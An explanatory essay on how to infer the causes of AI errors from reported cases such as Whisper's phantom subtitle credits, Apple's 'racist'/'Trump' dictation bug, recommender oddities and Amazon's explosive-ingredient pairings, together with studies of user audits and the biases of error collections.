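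It isn't plausible that recordings of traffic and animals contain 12,500 missed instances of someone thanking an audience. If the system were mishearing sounds as words, the text should depend on the sound. But when the team cut or extended 200 recordings to ten seconds, only 31 percent of the resulting texts matched those from the original recordings.

That leaves common English and video subtitles. "Thank you" fits both, as do "so", "the" and "you", which were also among the ten most common outputs. "Thanks for watching" fits subtitles much better, because people rarely say it except at the end of a video. The phrase is strong evidence about the training data because it is common in subtitles, uncommon in most other English and absent from the audio. If it had been in the audio, Whisper could simply have transcribed it correctly, and if it were common everywhere, Whisper could have learned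 it from almost any text. The likelihood ratio is high because the output is quite likely if Whisper learned from subtitles and very unlikely otherwise.

The Amara credit is rarer but more informative about the training data. Presenters say "thanks for watching" aloud, so Whisper could have learned that phrase from accurate transcripts. But nobody reads out a subtitler's credit, so its appearance suggests that some training examples paired text with audio in which nobody spoke those words. A model trained on such examples may learn to write text over silence. Whisper also often wrote "bark" or "woof" for recordings of animals, which would be wrong in a transcript but reasonable in subtitles for deaf viewers.

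If the credits did come from the quiet ends of videos, silence should trigger stock phrases more often than noise does. Barański and colleagues ran a relevant experiment, though for another purpose. They added either silence or non-speech sounds to short recordings of speech and searched the transcripts for a list of phrases that Whisper typically invents. Based on their figures, about 11.5 percent of the recordings with silence produced a phrase from the list, compared with about 4.6 percent of those with non-speech sounds. This agrees with the prediction, but the silence test used only 960 files.

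The training data doesn't fully explain these errors. In the experiment with 200 recordings, Whisper produced text for 52 percent of the one-second versions, 12 percent of the ten-second versions and 62 percent of the thirty-second versions. Nothing about subtitles predicts the dip at ten seconds. Whisper processes audio in 30-second segments and predicts each word partly from the words before it. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) interprets the effect of length as a sign that this word-by-word procedure contributes to the hallucinations. So the reason Whisper writes anything at all may differ from the reason it writes "thanks for watching".

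How often the error occurs depends heavily on the recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that the same version of Whisper produced text 86.88 percent of the time on a different set of recordings without speech. An earlier study by Koenecke and colleagues found invented content in only about 1 percent of Whisper's transcripts, with higher rates for recordings that had long pauses. When Barański and colleagues used a separate program to remove everything except speech before transcription, the share of recordings with detectable inventions fell from about 21 percent to 0.2 percent. Someone who tested only a product with such a filter would find almost nothing wrong, although Whisper itself would be unchanged.

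### Apple's dictation and the word "racist"

On 25 February 2025 a video on TikTok showed an iPhone user dictating the word "racist". The phone briefly displayed "Trump" and then corrected itself. The New York Times' *Apple’s dictation system transcribes the word ‘racist’ as ‘Trump’* (2025) reports that the newspaper reproduced the error several times, and The Washington Times (2025) cites similar tests by the Wall Street Journal. The Verge could not reproduce the error. Associated Press' *Apple to fix iPhone dictation glitch that suggests replacing the word 'racist'* (2025) reports that the agency could not either, but it tried a day later, when Apple was already releasing a fix.

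Apple said the error happened because its speech recognition models sometimes show a word with some "phonetic overlap" before they settle on the right one. It said other words with an "r" triggered the same error. CNN's *iPhone users said a bug was causing their phones to type "Trump"* (2025) points out that Apple didn't explain why the name that appeared was Trump's.

John Burkey, a former member of Apple's Siri team, doubted this account. The New York Times, quoted in Daring Fireball's *iOS Voice Dictation Bug (?) Briefly Flashes the Word ‘Trump’* (2025), reported him saying that the error seemed to have begun after an update to Apple's servers and that it "smells like a serious prank". He thought somebody had slipped something into the code or the data. AppleInsider suggested a third cause, that the two words often appear near each other in the text and speech the software learned from.

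These explanations predict different errors. A line of code that replaces "racist" with "Trump" should work nearly every time and affect no other word. If the association between the words is to blame, related words such as "bigot" should trigger the error, while "racing" should not. If similar sounds are to blame, "racing" should trigger the error and "bigot" should not, and "tramp" should trigger it more often than "racing".

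Nobody published exactly this test, but reporters and users tried other words. 9to5Mac's *Apple blames ‘phonetic overlap’ for iOS dictation replacing ‘racist’ with ‘Trump’* reports the Wall Street Journal's finding that "rampant" and "rampage" also produced "Trump". Wehner (2025), in *Apple iPhone's voice-to-text feature periodically shows 'Trump' when user says 'racist'*, describes repeated tests by Fox News in which the phone usually wrote "racist" correctly but sometimes wrote "Trump", "reinhold" or "you".

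These results make a simple replacement rule unlikely, because the error was intermittent and affected several words. They also count against a learned association between "racist" and "Trump", since "rampage" is not as closely connected with Trump. That explanation was already doubtful, because words that often appear near each other don't usually replace each other. Software that had learned the association should be more likely to write "Trump" after "racist" than in place of it.

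Apple's explanation is still possible, but it is incomplete. "Rampage" contains "ramp", which sounds like part of "Trump", whereas "racist" shares little with the name except the "r". Something must have made "Trump" more likely than the many words that sound closer to "racist". The new version might, for instance, have given extra weight to names in the news, in which case other prominent names should have appeared too.

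One version of the prank theory also remains possible. Someone could have labeled a number of recordings of "racist" as "Trump", and training could then have spread the error to words that begin similarly. Whether the error appeared would have depended on the speaker's pronunciation. An accidental fault in the data would look much the same from outside, so only Apple's records could distinguish the two. 9to5Mac conceded that the other r-words gave some support to Apple's account, but still chose to believe it was a prank.

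Sometimes a single extra input is enough to cast doubt on an obvious explanation. In September 2024 a video showed Amazon's voice assistant Alexa giving reasons to vote for Kamala Harris but refusing to give any for Donald Trump. Alexa also refused to give reasons to vote for Joe Biden, which counts against the obvious explanation that it had learned to favour Democrats. According to a source whom Wehner cites, Amazon had written rules that blocked such questions about Trump and Biden but had not added one for Harris, because hardly anyone was asking about her. A missing rule like this is easy to leave off a list of possible causes.

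### The second toilet seat

People often complain that they buy a toilet seat online and then get offers for more toilet seats. They usually conclude that the software treats one purchase as a sign of lasting interest. They may be right, but the offers could also be profitable for the shop.

Suppose a shop can show one offer to each of 10,000 people who bought a toilet seat last week. The numbers in this table are invented.

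| Offer | Buyers if the shop shows it | Buyers if it doesn't | Extra buyers | Profit per sale | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another toilet seat | 60 | 20 | 40 | £10 | £400 |
| Bath mat | 50 | 25 | 25 | £6 | £150 |
| Bestselling novel | 45 | 15 | 30 | £3 | £90 |

Sixty people buy a second seat, perhaps because they have another bathroom or the first seat didn't fit. Most of the other 9,940 probably find the offer absurd. Each person who complains is right about their own needs, but the shop is choosing for all 10,000, and a purchase rate of 0.6 percent is enough to make the second seat the best of the three options for both sales and profit.

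Now suppose that 57 of the 60 would have bought a second seat without the offer, because people whose seat doesn't fit will look for another anyway. The offer then adds only three sales and £30 of profit, which makes it the worst choice. But a recommender that learns from purchases made after an offer would still choose it, because 60 is more than 50 or 45. The system has learned a bad proxy because it relies on purchases that follow an offer, when the shop wants purchases caused by the offer.

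A shopper sees the same toilet seat in both situations. The shop can tell the two situations apart by withholding the offer from a random group of shoppers and counting how many buy a seat anyway.

Even with the original numbers, sales might be the wrong thing to maximise. The seat earns £250 more than the bath mat per 10,000 people, or 2.5 pence per person. If a ridiculous offer makes people trust the shop a little less, and the shop loses more than 2.5 pence per person in later sales as a result, the bath mat is the better choice. Those losses would occur months later, and the shop might never connect them with the offer.

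Other explanations don't involve any calculation about second seats. For example, the advertising system may have no record of the purchase. Digital Trends reports that adverts that follow people around the internet usually rely on an identifier for a particular device, so someone who looks at couches on a phone and then buys one on a computer may keep seeing couch adverts on the phone.

The offer may also come from a panel meant for people who have not yet bought the item. *Why online recommendations make it easier to hit “buy”*, from Emory University's Goizueta Business School, explains that a page for a coffee maker may recommend filters to go with it or competing coffee makers. Shops call these *co-purchase* and *co-view* recommendations because they come from records of what people buy together and what they look at together. People compare several toilet seats before choosing one, so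 co-view records will link toilet seats with other toilet seats, which is useful to shoppers only until they buy one.

A shopper can test some of these causes. If the offers continue because the system has no record of the purchase, they should stop when the shopper views and buys on the same device and account. If they come from a co-view panel, people who have never bought a toilet seat should see the same offers on the same page. A shopper could also buy a toilet seat and a bag of coffee together. If the system has learned how often people replace things, it should then offer coffee far more often than toilet seats. But these tests can't show how many of the other 9,999 people bought a second seat.

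Wu and Xian (2024), in *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems*, warn that users of recommendation systems may blame a feature that had nothing to do with the result. They cite earlier research in which people who pooled their observations struggled to choose between explanations because the reports lacked details such as users' demographics. Wu and Xian propose a browser extension that records what users saw and did, with prompts that ask what would happen if one feature changed. They also argue that evidence of harm to a single user matters even if nobody can reproduce it. That argument is reasonable for deciding whether a company should act, but it doesn't make the user's explanation more likely to be right.

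### The "bomb ingredients" on Amazon

Channel 4 News' *Potentially deadly bomb ingredients are ‘frequently bought together’ on Amazon* (2017) appeared on 18 September 2017, three days after a home-made bomb injured 30 people on a London Underground train. On the page for a chemical used in food production, Amazon's "Frequently bought together" panel offered the other ingredients of black powder, the traditional form of gunpowder. Another page led in the same way to the ingredients of thermite, a mixture of metal powders that burns hot enough to cut steel. On some of these pages, the "Customers who bought this item also bought" panel offered push-button switches, battery connectors and steel ball bearings, which the report described as often used for shrapnel.

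The pairings were real. The New Daily's *Amazon reviews algorithm after recommending bomb ingredients to customers* (2017) found them independently, and Amazon did not deny them. The company said in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Amazon Reviewing Its Site After Being Found to Suggest Bomb-Making Ingredients* (2017) that it was reviewing its website to make sure it presented such products "in an appropriate manner".

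Maciej Cegłowski, who writes the blog Idle Words, replied to the broadcast two days later in *Anatomy of a Moral Panic* (2017). He argued that the pairings came from hobbyists who legally make small amounts of black powder for fireworks, model rockets and antique guns. They grind the ingredients in a rotating drum full of ball bearings, so they buy ball bearings along with the chemicals. He attributed the thermite pairing to chemistry teachers, who use the ingredients for a classroom demonstration. Bombers could have produced the pairings, he wrote, only if thousands or tens of thousands of people were buying bomb parts through accounts in their own names.

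Cegłowski is almost certainly right that most of the buyers were harmless. Hobbyists and teachers vastly outnumber bombers, so a joint purchase that both groups might make is much more likely to come from a hobbyist or a teacher. But the figure of thousands is a guess, because outsiders don't know how many joint purchases Amazon required, and for rare products it could be very few. Suppose 400 people a year buy the food chemical, and one in 20,000 of Amazon's customers buys the second ingredient. On average, only 0.02 of the 400 would buy both by chance. If ten people do, that is 500 times as many as expected, and a panel that ranks products by this ratio could put the pair at the top.

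If ten customers can create a pairing, the argument that there are too few bombers to do so is no longer convincing, and Cegłowski can argue only that hobbyists outnumber bombers. That is still a good argument about the chemicals, but a weaker one about the other products. Cegłowski doesn't explain the switches and connectors separately, though people who launch model rockets would have a use for them because they need an electrical ignition system.

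Amazon's purchase records could settle who the buyers were, most usefully by showing what else they bought. Orders from customers who also bought grinding drums, rocket parts or supplies for antique guns would support Cegłowski's explanation, and so would orders from school accounts. Quantities would also help, because British law at the time allowed a private individual to make only 100 grams of black powder, whereas Channel 4 had been able to fill a basket with up to 45 kilograms of ingredients. Many large single orders from new accounts, with no sign of a hobby, would support the alarming interpretation. If the order dates showed that most of the joint purchases happened after the panel first displayed the pairing, the panel may have created much of the pattern, and there may have been very few original buyers.

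None of these records would show whether the panel helps dangerous customers, a question raised by the Channel 4 report's statement that Amazon's algorithm "guides users" to the combinations. It could help them even if hobbyists had created every pairing. Cegłowski thought this far-fetched, because instructions are easy to find and nobody becomes a bomber through shopping suggestions. To measure the effect, Amazon would have to hide the panel from a random group of people who viewed the food chemical, then compare how often people with and without the panel went on to buy the other ingredients. The comparison still would not show what the buyers intended to do with them.

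The panel seems to have correctly predicted what people buy together, so the case provides little evidence that the system had learned a poor proxy for joint purchases. It does show that joint purchases are a poor proxy for what a shop should recommend, at least for products that are dangerous in combination. It also shows that Amazon either had no rule for such products or had one that missed these.

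### Writing explanations that can be tested

The following procedure takes a few minutes for a caption and rather longer for a recommendation.

1. Add to the record of the error what the right output would have been. For a recommendation, write down what the company might have been trying to increase, such as clicks, sales or profit.
2. Write one possible cause for each part of the system that could have produced the error, including a rule that somebody forgot to add. Include at least one cause under which the system did what its owner wanted.
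3. Separate the question of why there was an error at all from the question of why it took this form. Whisper's training data explains the words "thanks for watching" better than it explains why short and long recordings set them off.
4. For each cause, name an input that nobody has tried and the output it should produce. "Alexa is biased" is too vague to test until somebody turns it into "Alexa will give reasons to vote for Biden".
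5. Find inputs for which the causes predict different outputs. Include one for which the favourite explanation predicts a correct answer, and look for errors of the opposite kind in the same version of the same system.
6. Before running anything, decide how many times to try each input and which result would be enough to abandon the favourite.
7. If two causes predict the same output for every input an outsider can try, keep both and name the internal record that would separate them.
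8. If the results fit none of the causes, go back to the second step, because the list is missing one.

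## How often people guess the cause correctly from errors

Most people who have seen a few errors favour one explanation before they list the possible causes. The best evidence on how often such guesses are right comes from an experiment with an object detector, software that finds named objects in photographs. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 people sets of photographs containing many of the detector's mistakes and asked them to describe the kind of photograph on which it fails. The team then tested these descriptions on new photographs and found that about half of the descriptions were correct.

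The detector looked for airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli in everyday scenes, and the study used only errors in which it missed an object. The team prepared 60 sets of 20 photographs, each showing one kind of object. Twenty sets were random samples of the detector's misses. The algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot each produced 20 sets by grouping similar photographs with a high error rate. Each participant described 12 sets, and three people worked separately on every set, producing 180 hypotheses.

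To test a hypothesis such as "giraffes with zebras", the team searched for photographs that matched it, checked them by eye and kept up to 40. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the detector's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the same object. The team found enough photographs to test 136 hypotheses.

| Photographs shown | Correct hypotheses | Average number of the 20 photographs that fitted the hypothesis |
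|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% | 8.8 |
| Sets from PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Sets from Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| All sets | 51% | |

Only the difference between Domino and the random misses was statistically significant. The overall figure is also uncertain because 44 of the 180 hypotheses were not tested. The share that is correct could be anywhere from 39 percent, if all 44 are false, to 63 percent, if all are true.

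People scored 35 percent even with random misses, which had no common theme by design. They may have named conditions that make detection harder for almost any system, such as a small or half-hidden object. A person could guess these without seeing any errors. The experiment had no group that guessed without looking at errors, so it doesn't show how much the photographs helped.

In the algorithms' sets, the number of photographs that fitted a hypothesis had almost no correlation with whether it was correct (0.06) or with the size of the drop in accuracy (0.08). Discarding the hypotheses that fitted fewer than 15 of the 20 photographs would not have helped, since 60 percent of the rest were correct, compared with 61 percent of all hypotheses about these sets. Yet people tend to trust a description more when it covers nearly all the examples, and earlier researchers had used this kind of fit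 to judge the algorithms.

All three viewers gave the same description for only 25 percent of the algorithms' sets, and they gave three different descriptions for 30 percent. Different descriptions can all be true, since a detector may miss both distant giraffes and giraffes behind trees. But given this disagreement, a second person looking at the same errors will often think of something the first didn't.

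### Why a tidy collection misleads

Johnson and colleagues think fit predicts so little because the algorithms look for groups with many errors, and so may leave out similar photographs that the detector handled correctly. The detector missed 17 percent of the giraffes. Suppose (the other numbers are invented) that 200 of 1,000 giraffe photographs also contain a zebra, and that the detector misses the giraffe in 34 of those and in 136 of the other 800. Both rates are 17 percent, so the zebras make no difference.

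An algorithm could still return a set with 18 of those 34 misses and two successes. Anyone who sees the set will notice the zebras, and "giraffes with zebras" will fit all 20 photographs. The viewer doesn't see the other 164 photographs in which the detector found a giraffe next to a zebra.

The general relation is

miss rate with the cue / overall miss rate = share of misses with the cue / share of all photographs with the cue

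Here 20 percent of the misses contain a zebra, but so do 20 percent of all the photographs, so the ratio is 1. A collection of errors gives some idea of how common zebras are among the misses, but not of how common they are among giraffe photographs in general. People who collect absurd captions online create the same problem without an algorithm, because hardly anyone posts a correct caption.

### Guessing with the successes in view

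In *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024), 26 non-experts saw a classifier's correct answers as well as its errors. They looked at one class of photographs at a time, with the correctly and incorrectly labelled ones side by side, and completed the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". The software then scored how well their phrase separated the errors from the correct answers, and they could try again. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes on each of two datasets.

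One dataset was the standard waterbirds and landbirds example, in which the background predicts the type of bird. Of the 25 highest-scoring participant phrases that Lee and colleagues list, 18 name scenery, such as forest, trees or water. In the other dataset, the classifier had to recognise blond hair, and hair colour was correlated with gender. About half of the highest-scoring phrases for that dataset name men. Lower-scoring phrases included "length of leg", "teeth" and "signs".

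The team then retrained the classifiers to do equally well on photographs with and without the feature a participant had named. Accuracy on the group each classifier handled worst averaged 69.8 percent for birds, up from 63.4 percent after ordinary training, and 83.7 percent for hair, up from 31.1 percent. These averages overstate how useful the participants' guesses were, because they count only the phrase from each person that worked best after retraining. Overall accuracy on birds fell from 96.0 to 84.1 percent.

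The results aren't directly comparable with the 51 percent in the detector experiment, because Lee and colleagues chose datasets with a strong, known shortcut, whereas the detector's errors were whatever its training happened to produce. Still, the low scores for "teeth" and "signs" show the value of quick feedback. Participants in the detector experiment couldn't try out their descriptions, and one of them asked for a way to do so.

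Some of the participants' discoveries may not involve a proxy. For instance, they noticed that the hair classifier often failed on people with dark blond or bleached hair. The classifier may have learned something irrelevant about these people, but the labels could also be inconsistent, since people disagree about which shades count as blond.

### From where a system fails to why

Viewers in the detector experiment guessed where the detector fails, which is easier than guessing which proxy it uses. All three viewers of one set wrote that it does badly on broccoli on pizza. If they were right, the cause could be that the pieces are too small, that melted cheese hides them, that the detector learned to expect broccoli beside other vegetables on a plate, or that the people who labelled the training photographs ignored broccoli on pizzas. Someone who names the right proxy can usually predict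 where the system will fail, but the reverse isn't true, so people probably name the right proxy less than half the time.

The participants were also computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. The general public might do worse, though experts in a subject, such as doctors looking at errors on X-rays, might do better.

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) showed crowd workers photographs in which a classifier had wrongly judged whether someone was wearing glasses, and asked them why it had failed. Ten people with machine learning experience then explored the 163 short explanations in a tool called Deblinder and formed hypotheses. Seven proposed thin, clear or missing rims, five dark lenses, and four covered eyes. One thought the classifier confused eyebrows with frames.

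This is much more agreement than in the detector experiment, but it is weak evidence that the favourite hypothesis is true. All ten had read the same explanations, in a display that printed common phrases in larger type, so their guesses weren't independent.

Cabrera and colleagues give two reasons why such reports can't establish a cause. The classifier may handle most people with clear rims correctly. Or everyone with clear rims in the failed photographs may have worn their glasses low on the face, and that position may have caused the error. Counting the photographs the classifier got right wouldn't solve this second problem if people with clear rims generally wear their glasses lower. Deblinder therefore lets users upload an edited photograph, for example with the rims darkened, to see whether the answer changes.

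The team also retrained the classifier with 673 extra photographs that matched the most common hypotheses. At almost every size of training set, this helped more than adding 644 ordinary photographs of people with and without glasses, so the hypotheses as a group identified real weaknesses. But the extra photographs included both clear glasses and covered faces, so it's unclear which hypothesis accounts for the improvement.

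### Explanation tools and unknown cues

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether software that explains a model's answers can replace guessing at the cause of the model's errors. They deliberately trained classifiers to rely on a cue, such as a tag pasted onto the photographs of one class. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the cue to other photographs changed its answer to that class more than 85 percent of the time.

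In the study's human experiment, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw only its predictions. Others also saw a heat map of the pixels that mattered, a list of influential training photographs, or the results of *concept activation*, which measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept that a person has named. The team warned half the groups that the classifier might rely on an irrelevant cue.

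Without a warning, participants gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3 with each of the tools and 4 with predictions alone, so no tool led them to clearly reject it. With a warning, only those who used concept activation clearly rejected it, with a median rating of 2. But the warning also lowered their median rating of a sound classifier from 4 to 3. The gap between the two classifiers was one point with or without the warning, so the warning may have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling the classifiers apart.

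Heat maps can also support a false guess. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps often highlighted the tag even for classifiers that did not rely on it. Concept activation was less prone to false alarms, but it can only test for concepts someone has thought of, and it failed to detect a blurred background even when the researchers tested for one.

### How users look for causes

Users of a deployed product choose their own inputs, so they can test a guess immediately. DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied how 23 people do this. The participants searched Google Images for harmful bias while thinking aloud, kept a diary for two weeks and discussed some of their findings in small workshops. The diaries contained 160 reports, 86 from deliberate searching and the rest from everyday use.

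Fourteen participants made sense of results by comparing them. One searched for "good neighborhood" and then for "bad neighborhood". Two whose results had shown mostly nagging women searched for nagging men. These comparisons resemble the minimal pairs of a controlled audit, but participants didn't always interpret them consistently. When the results included a single picture of someone from a minority group, some people concluded that the results were unbalanced and others that everyone was represented.

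Some participants searched for a term because they expected bias, found little or no evidence of it and still concluded they had been right. DeVos and colleagues suggest this may be confirmation bias. But one participant who had expected pictures of cooking to show mainly women changed their mind after seeing the results.

Participants found it harder to identify causes than patterns. Some blamed Google's intentions, while others blamed the available pictures, other people's searches or personalisation. After discussion, one workshop group concluded only that several factors were probably involved, and another listed what it would still need to know, including the user's search history and whether personalised advertising was on.

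Other work on user audits focuses more on whether people find real problems than on whether they explain them correctly. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a platform, designed with users and industry practitioners, that is intended to make users' findings useful to AI developers. A report can be useful to developers even if the user's explanation is wrong.

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 17 people without technical training examined Perspective API, a tool that rates how toxic a text is. Each person rated a small number of comments. Software then predicted that person's ratings for a much larger collection and showed where they would differ from the model's. The participants confirmed problems that experts had already reported. They also raised less familiar ones, including that the model was too lenient on veiled hate and too harsh on slurs that the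 targeted communities had reclaimed.

As with the sheep captions, errors in both directions suggest that the model used a proxy, perhaps offensive words, more than they suggest a badly set threshold. But the participants had established only where they disagreed with the model, and part of that disagreement may be about what counts as toxic.

### Letting language models guess

Researchers increasingly use language models to turn groups of errors into hypotheses. *VISLIX* (2025) presents a system in which language models describe what an object detector's errors have in common. People can then test their own ideas by searching for more photographs. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds a statistical test. A model that handles both pictures and text finds the part of each photograph a hypothesis applies to, and the system checks whether errors become steadily more likely as the suspected feature becomes stronger.

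The test matters because an automatic description, whether plausible or absurd, may not identify a fault. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which Domino's automatic descriptions included "mammoth" for a task about birds. They also tried Bias-to-Text, an automated method that suggests keywords for a classifier's errors. For photographs of bighorn sheep it suggested "goat", which describes the animal more than any particular weakness. Bias-to-Text also found milder weaknesses than the researchers did. The classifier's average accuracy was 45.2 percent on the groups the method picked out and 21.1 percent on the groups the researchers found themselves.

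Current language models should make fewer blunders like "mammoth". But a better model given only the errors still can't determine how often the same feature appears among the successes. Even a steady rise in errors is only a correlation. A photograph of glasses worn low on the face could produce such a rise for clear rims even if the rims weren't the cause.

### Testing a guess before believing it

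An investigator should look for counterexamples first, because most people look for more cases like the ones they already have, and many tools retrieve the same kind. For the sheep captions, these would be photos of green hills whose captions don't falsely mention sheep, and photos without hills whose captions do. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should retrieve such cases automatically, though they did not test whether this improves people's guesses.

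It also helps to have several people guess independently, writing down their explanations before they see anyone else's and preferably before they read the comments under the original post. The purpose is to collect rival explanations rather than choose the most popular one, because a cue that seven out of ten people name may just be the most noticeable thing in the pictures.

To test a guess, the investigator must choose new inputs without knowing how the system will respond. Suppose the detector misses 17 percent of giraffes in general, and somebody thinks it misses 37 percent of those next to zebras. The investigator collects 40 new photographs of giraffes with zebras and decides in advance to accept the guess if the detector misses at least 11. If zebras make no difference, the guess will still pass by chance about 7 percent of the time. If the true rate is 37 percent, the guess will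 fail about 8 percent of the time. With ten photographs and a threshold of three misses, both risks exceed 20 percent.

Ideally the fresh inputs also come from a different source. Lee and colleagues used their own tool to find 31 suspect features in an ImageNet classifier, then checked them on a second collection with a different mix of photographs. Accuracy was again lower on the groups they had identified, which made it much less likely that they had only noticed accidents in the first collection. One weakness was that the classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but not on cars. The second check didn't show whether the classifier was relying on the building or had learned too little about car doors.

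## What a collection of reported errors can and cannot measure

An error enters a collection of public reports only if somebody sees the output, recognises that it is wrong, finds it worth sharing and convinces others that it happened. Some kinds of error meet these conditions far more easily than others, so forty screenshots may be less of an improvement on one than they seem.

Suppose an app captions a million photographs. It labels a bride as a cake in 1,000 of them and a van as a truck in another 1,000.

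| | Bride called a cake | Van called a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the app makes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors somebody notices | 500 | 200 |
| Errors somebody shares | 100 | 8 |
| Errors that others believe and record | 80 | 8 |

The app makes the two errors equally often, but the record contains ten times as many cake errors. People notice 2.5 times as many cake errors and are five times as likely to share the ones they notice. Sceptics then dismiss a fifth of the cake screenshots as fakes, which leaves a ratio of 2.5 × 5 × 0.8 = 10. Someone who sees only the bottom row can't work out the top one, because the record would look the same if the app made the cake error ten times as often and both errors passed the filters equally well.

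Counts of reported errors cannot be used to compare companies or groups of people, because they also depend on how many people use a product and how often they report its errors. A product with ten times as many users will attract roughly ten times as many reports at the same error rate, and a group whose members post more, or post in English, will appear to experience more errors. Reports may also rise over time only because people learned from a news story what to look for.

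Selective reporting hides errors but doesn't normally create them, so one authentic report is enough to show that an error is possible. If the report includes the exact output, it also shows what form the error took. Whisper's subtitle credits, for example, would have been evidence about its training data even if nobody had counted them. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that an error doesn't occur, because an error can be very common and still go unreported if people find it boring.

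### Slips of the tongue

Linguists have argued about these problems for decades, because they too have tried to infer a hidden mechanism from errors that people happened to notice. In *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, Fromkin (1971) used more than 600 slips of the tongue that she, her colleagues and her friends had made or overheard, most of them in everyday speech. One speaker who meant to say "a current argument" said "an arrent curgument".

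In one slip of the tongue, "a current argument" became "an arrent curgument". The "c" moved from the first word to the second, and "a" became "an" to suit the new word. If the speaker had chosen the article before the sound moved, the result would have been "a arrent curgument". From this and other slips, such as "a kice ream cone" for "an ice cream cone", Fromkin concluded that the sound moves before the speaker chooses between "a" and "an". Her argument doesn't depend on how common such slips are. It would be in doubt only if slips like "a arrent curgument" also occurred and listeners kept missing them or mentally correcting them.

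Fromkin knew that her collection was not a random sample. She wrote that people unquestionably fail to hear many errors, and that she aimed to explain the ones she had. She included some kinds of error only if other listeners had also heard them or the speaker had corrected them, to guard against her own wish to hear them.

Another of Fromkin's claims depends much more on what listeners notice. She wrote that slips contain only sound sequences that the speaker's language permits, so an English speaker might say "plue" for "blue" but not "vlue". Many linguists took the near absence of forbidden sequences as a sign that the mind fits sounds into ready-made syllable templates. Cutler (1981), in *The reliability of speech error data*, objected that listeners detect some kinds of slip more readily than others. A listener may mishear "vlue" as "blue". Ferber (1995), in *Reliability and Validity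 of Slip-of-the-Tongue Corpora*, adds that nobody can check a slip that a listener wrote down from memory.

Alderete and Davies tested the objection in *Investigating Perceptual Biases, Data Reliability, and Data Discovery in a Methodology* (2018). They compared slips that listeners noted on the spot with slips found in audio recordings, which could be slowed down and replayed. The figures below come from *Speech errors and phonological patterns* (Alderete, Chan and colleagues, 2019). An *exchange* is a slip in which two sounds or words swap places, such as "heft lemisphere" for "left hemisphere".

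| Kind of slip | Noted on the spot (839 slips) | Found in recordings (533 slips) |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 47 (5.6%) | 2 (0.38%) |
| Contains a sequence English forbids | 8 (0.95%) | 17 (3.19%) |

The share of exchanges was about fifteen times as large among the slips noted on the spot as in the recordings, while the share of forbidden sequences was less than a third as large. The bias inflated one kind of slip and hid another, so no single correction could remove it. Some of the counts are very small, and the recordings were podcasts whereas the other slips came from live conversations, so the speakers may account for part of the difference. But both differences are in the direction we would expect if the objection is right. In three other collections, exchanges make up about 6, 35 and 54 percent of the errors.

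The missing slips mattered for the theory. In an earlier collection, about 99 percent of sound errors followed the rules of English, compared with about 94.5 percent in the newer database. Alderete and colleagues point out that a simple neural network from 1993, trained on English words and given no syllable templates, made errors that followed the rules up to about 96 percent of the time, so templates may be unnecessary. The team also shuffled the intruding sounds at random to calculate how often slips would follow the rules by chance. When a slip replaced the first consonant of a pair, as in "plue", 81 percent of the results were permissible, against 78 percent by chance. For the second consonant the figures were 100 and 83 percent, so speakers clearly did better than chance only on the second consonant.

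Adding more listeners is of limited help. Alderete and Davies found that different people caught different errors in the same recording, but the proportions of each kind were similar. This similarity doesn't prove that the proportions are accurate, because it would also result if everyone missed the same kinds of error.

The overlap between two listeners does make it possible to estimate how many errors both of them missed. If they work independently and every error is equally easy to hear, then

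total errors ≈ (errors the first finds × errors the second finds) / errors both find

If one listener finds 40 errors, another finds 30, and 12 are the same, the estimated total is 100 (40 × 30 / 12). Together they found 58, so they missed about 42. Some errors are easier to hear than others, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Alderete (2025), in *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database*, reports that trained collectors caught only about one error in three, even with recordings. They noted one every 2.43 minutes, but errors were estimated to occur at least once every 48.5 seconds.

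To apply this method to an AI product, two groups would have to search the same set of outputs without consulting each other. Comparing two incident databases wouldn't work, because their editors read mostly the same news.

### Counting AI incidents

The AI Incident Database is meant to index real-world harms and near harms from AI. It lists the loss of Amazon's sales ranks as Incident 15. The highest incident number on its home page in mid-November 2026 was 1828, which is an identifier rather than a count. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December.

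The OECD total is higher partly because it also counts "hazards" that might lead to harm later. Software searches the news and an AI model labels the results. On 2 December the hazards included a warning from Elon Musk about human extinction and a talk in which the Greek prime minister told students about deepfakes, neither of which is an error by an AI system.

Editors' choices influence what the AI Incident Database contains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incident numbers added from May to July, at least fifteen of which concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election there and then searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs in a country or involves a company. The previous *AI Incident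 Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), which covers 109 new numbers, describes similar searches of Balkan and other Southeastern European news for incidents that the database had missed.

These searches correct a bias towards English-language news, but they also make the totals harder to compare over time. The increase from 109 to 148 may reflect only how much Atherton searched. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* uses the same database for its yearly chart and cautions that the database probably misses many incidents because it relies on media reports. The figures for past years also change as editors add old cases.

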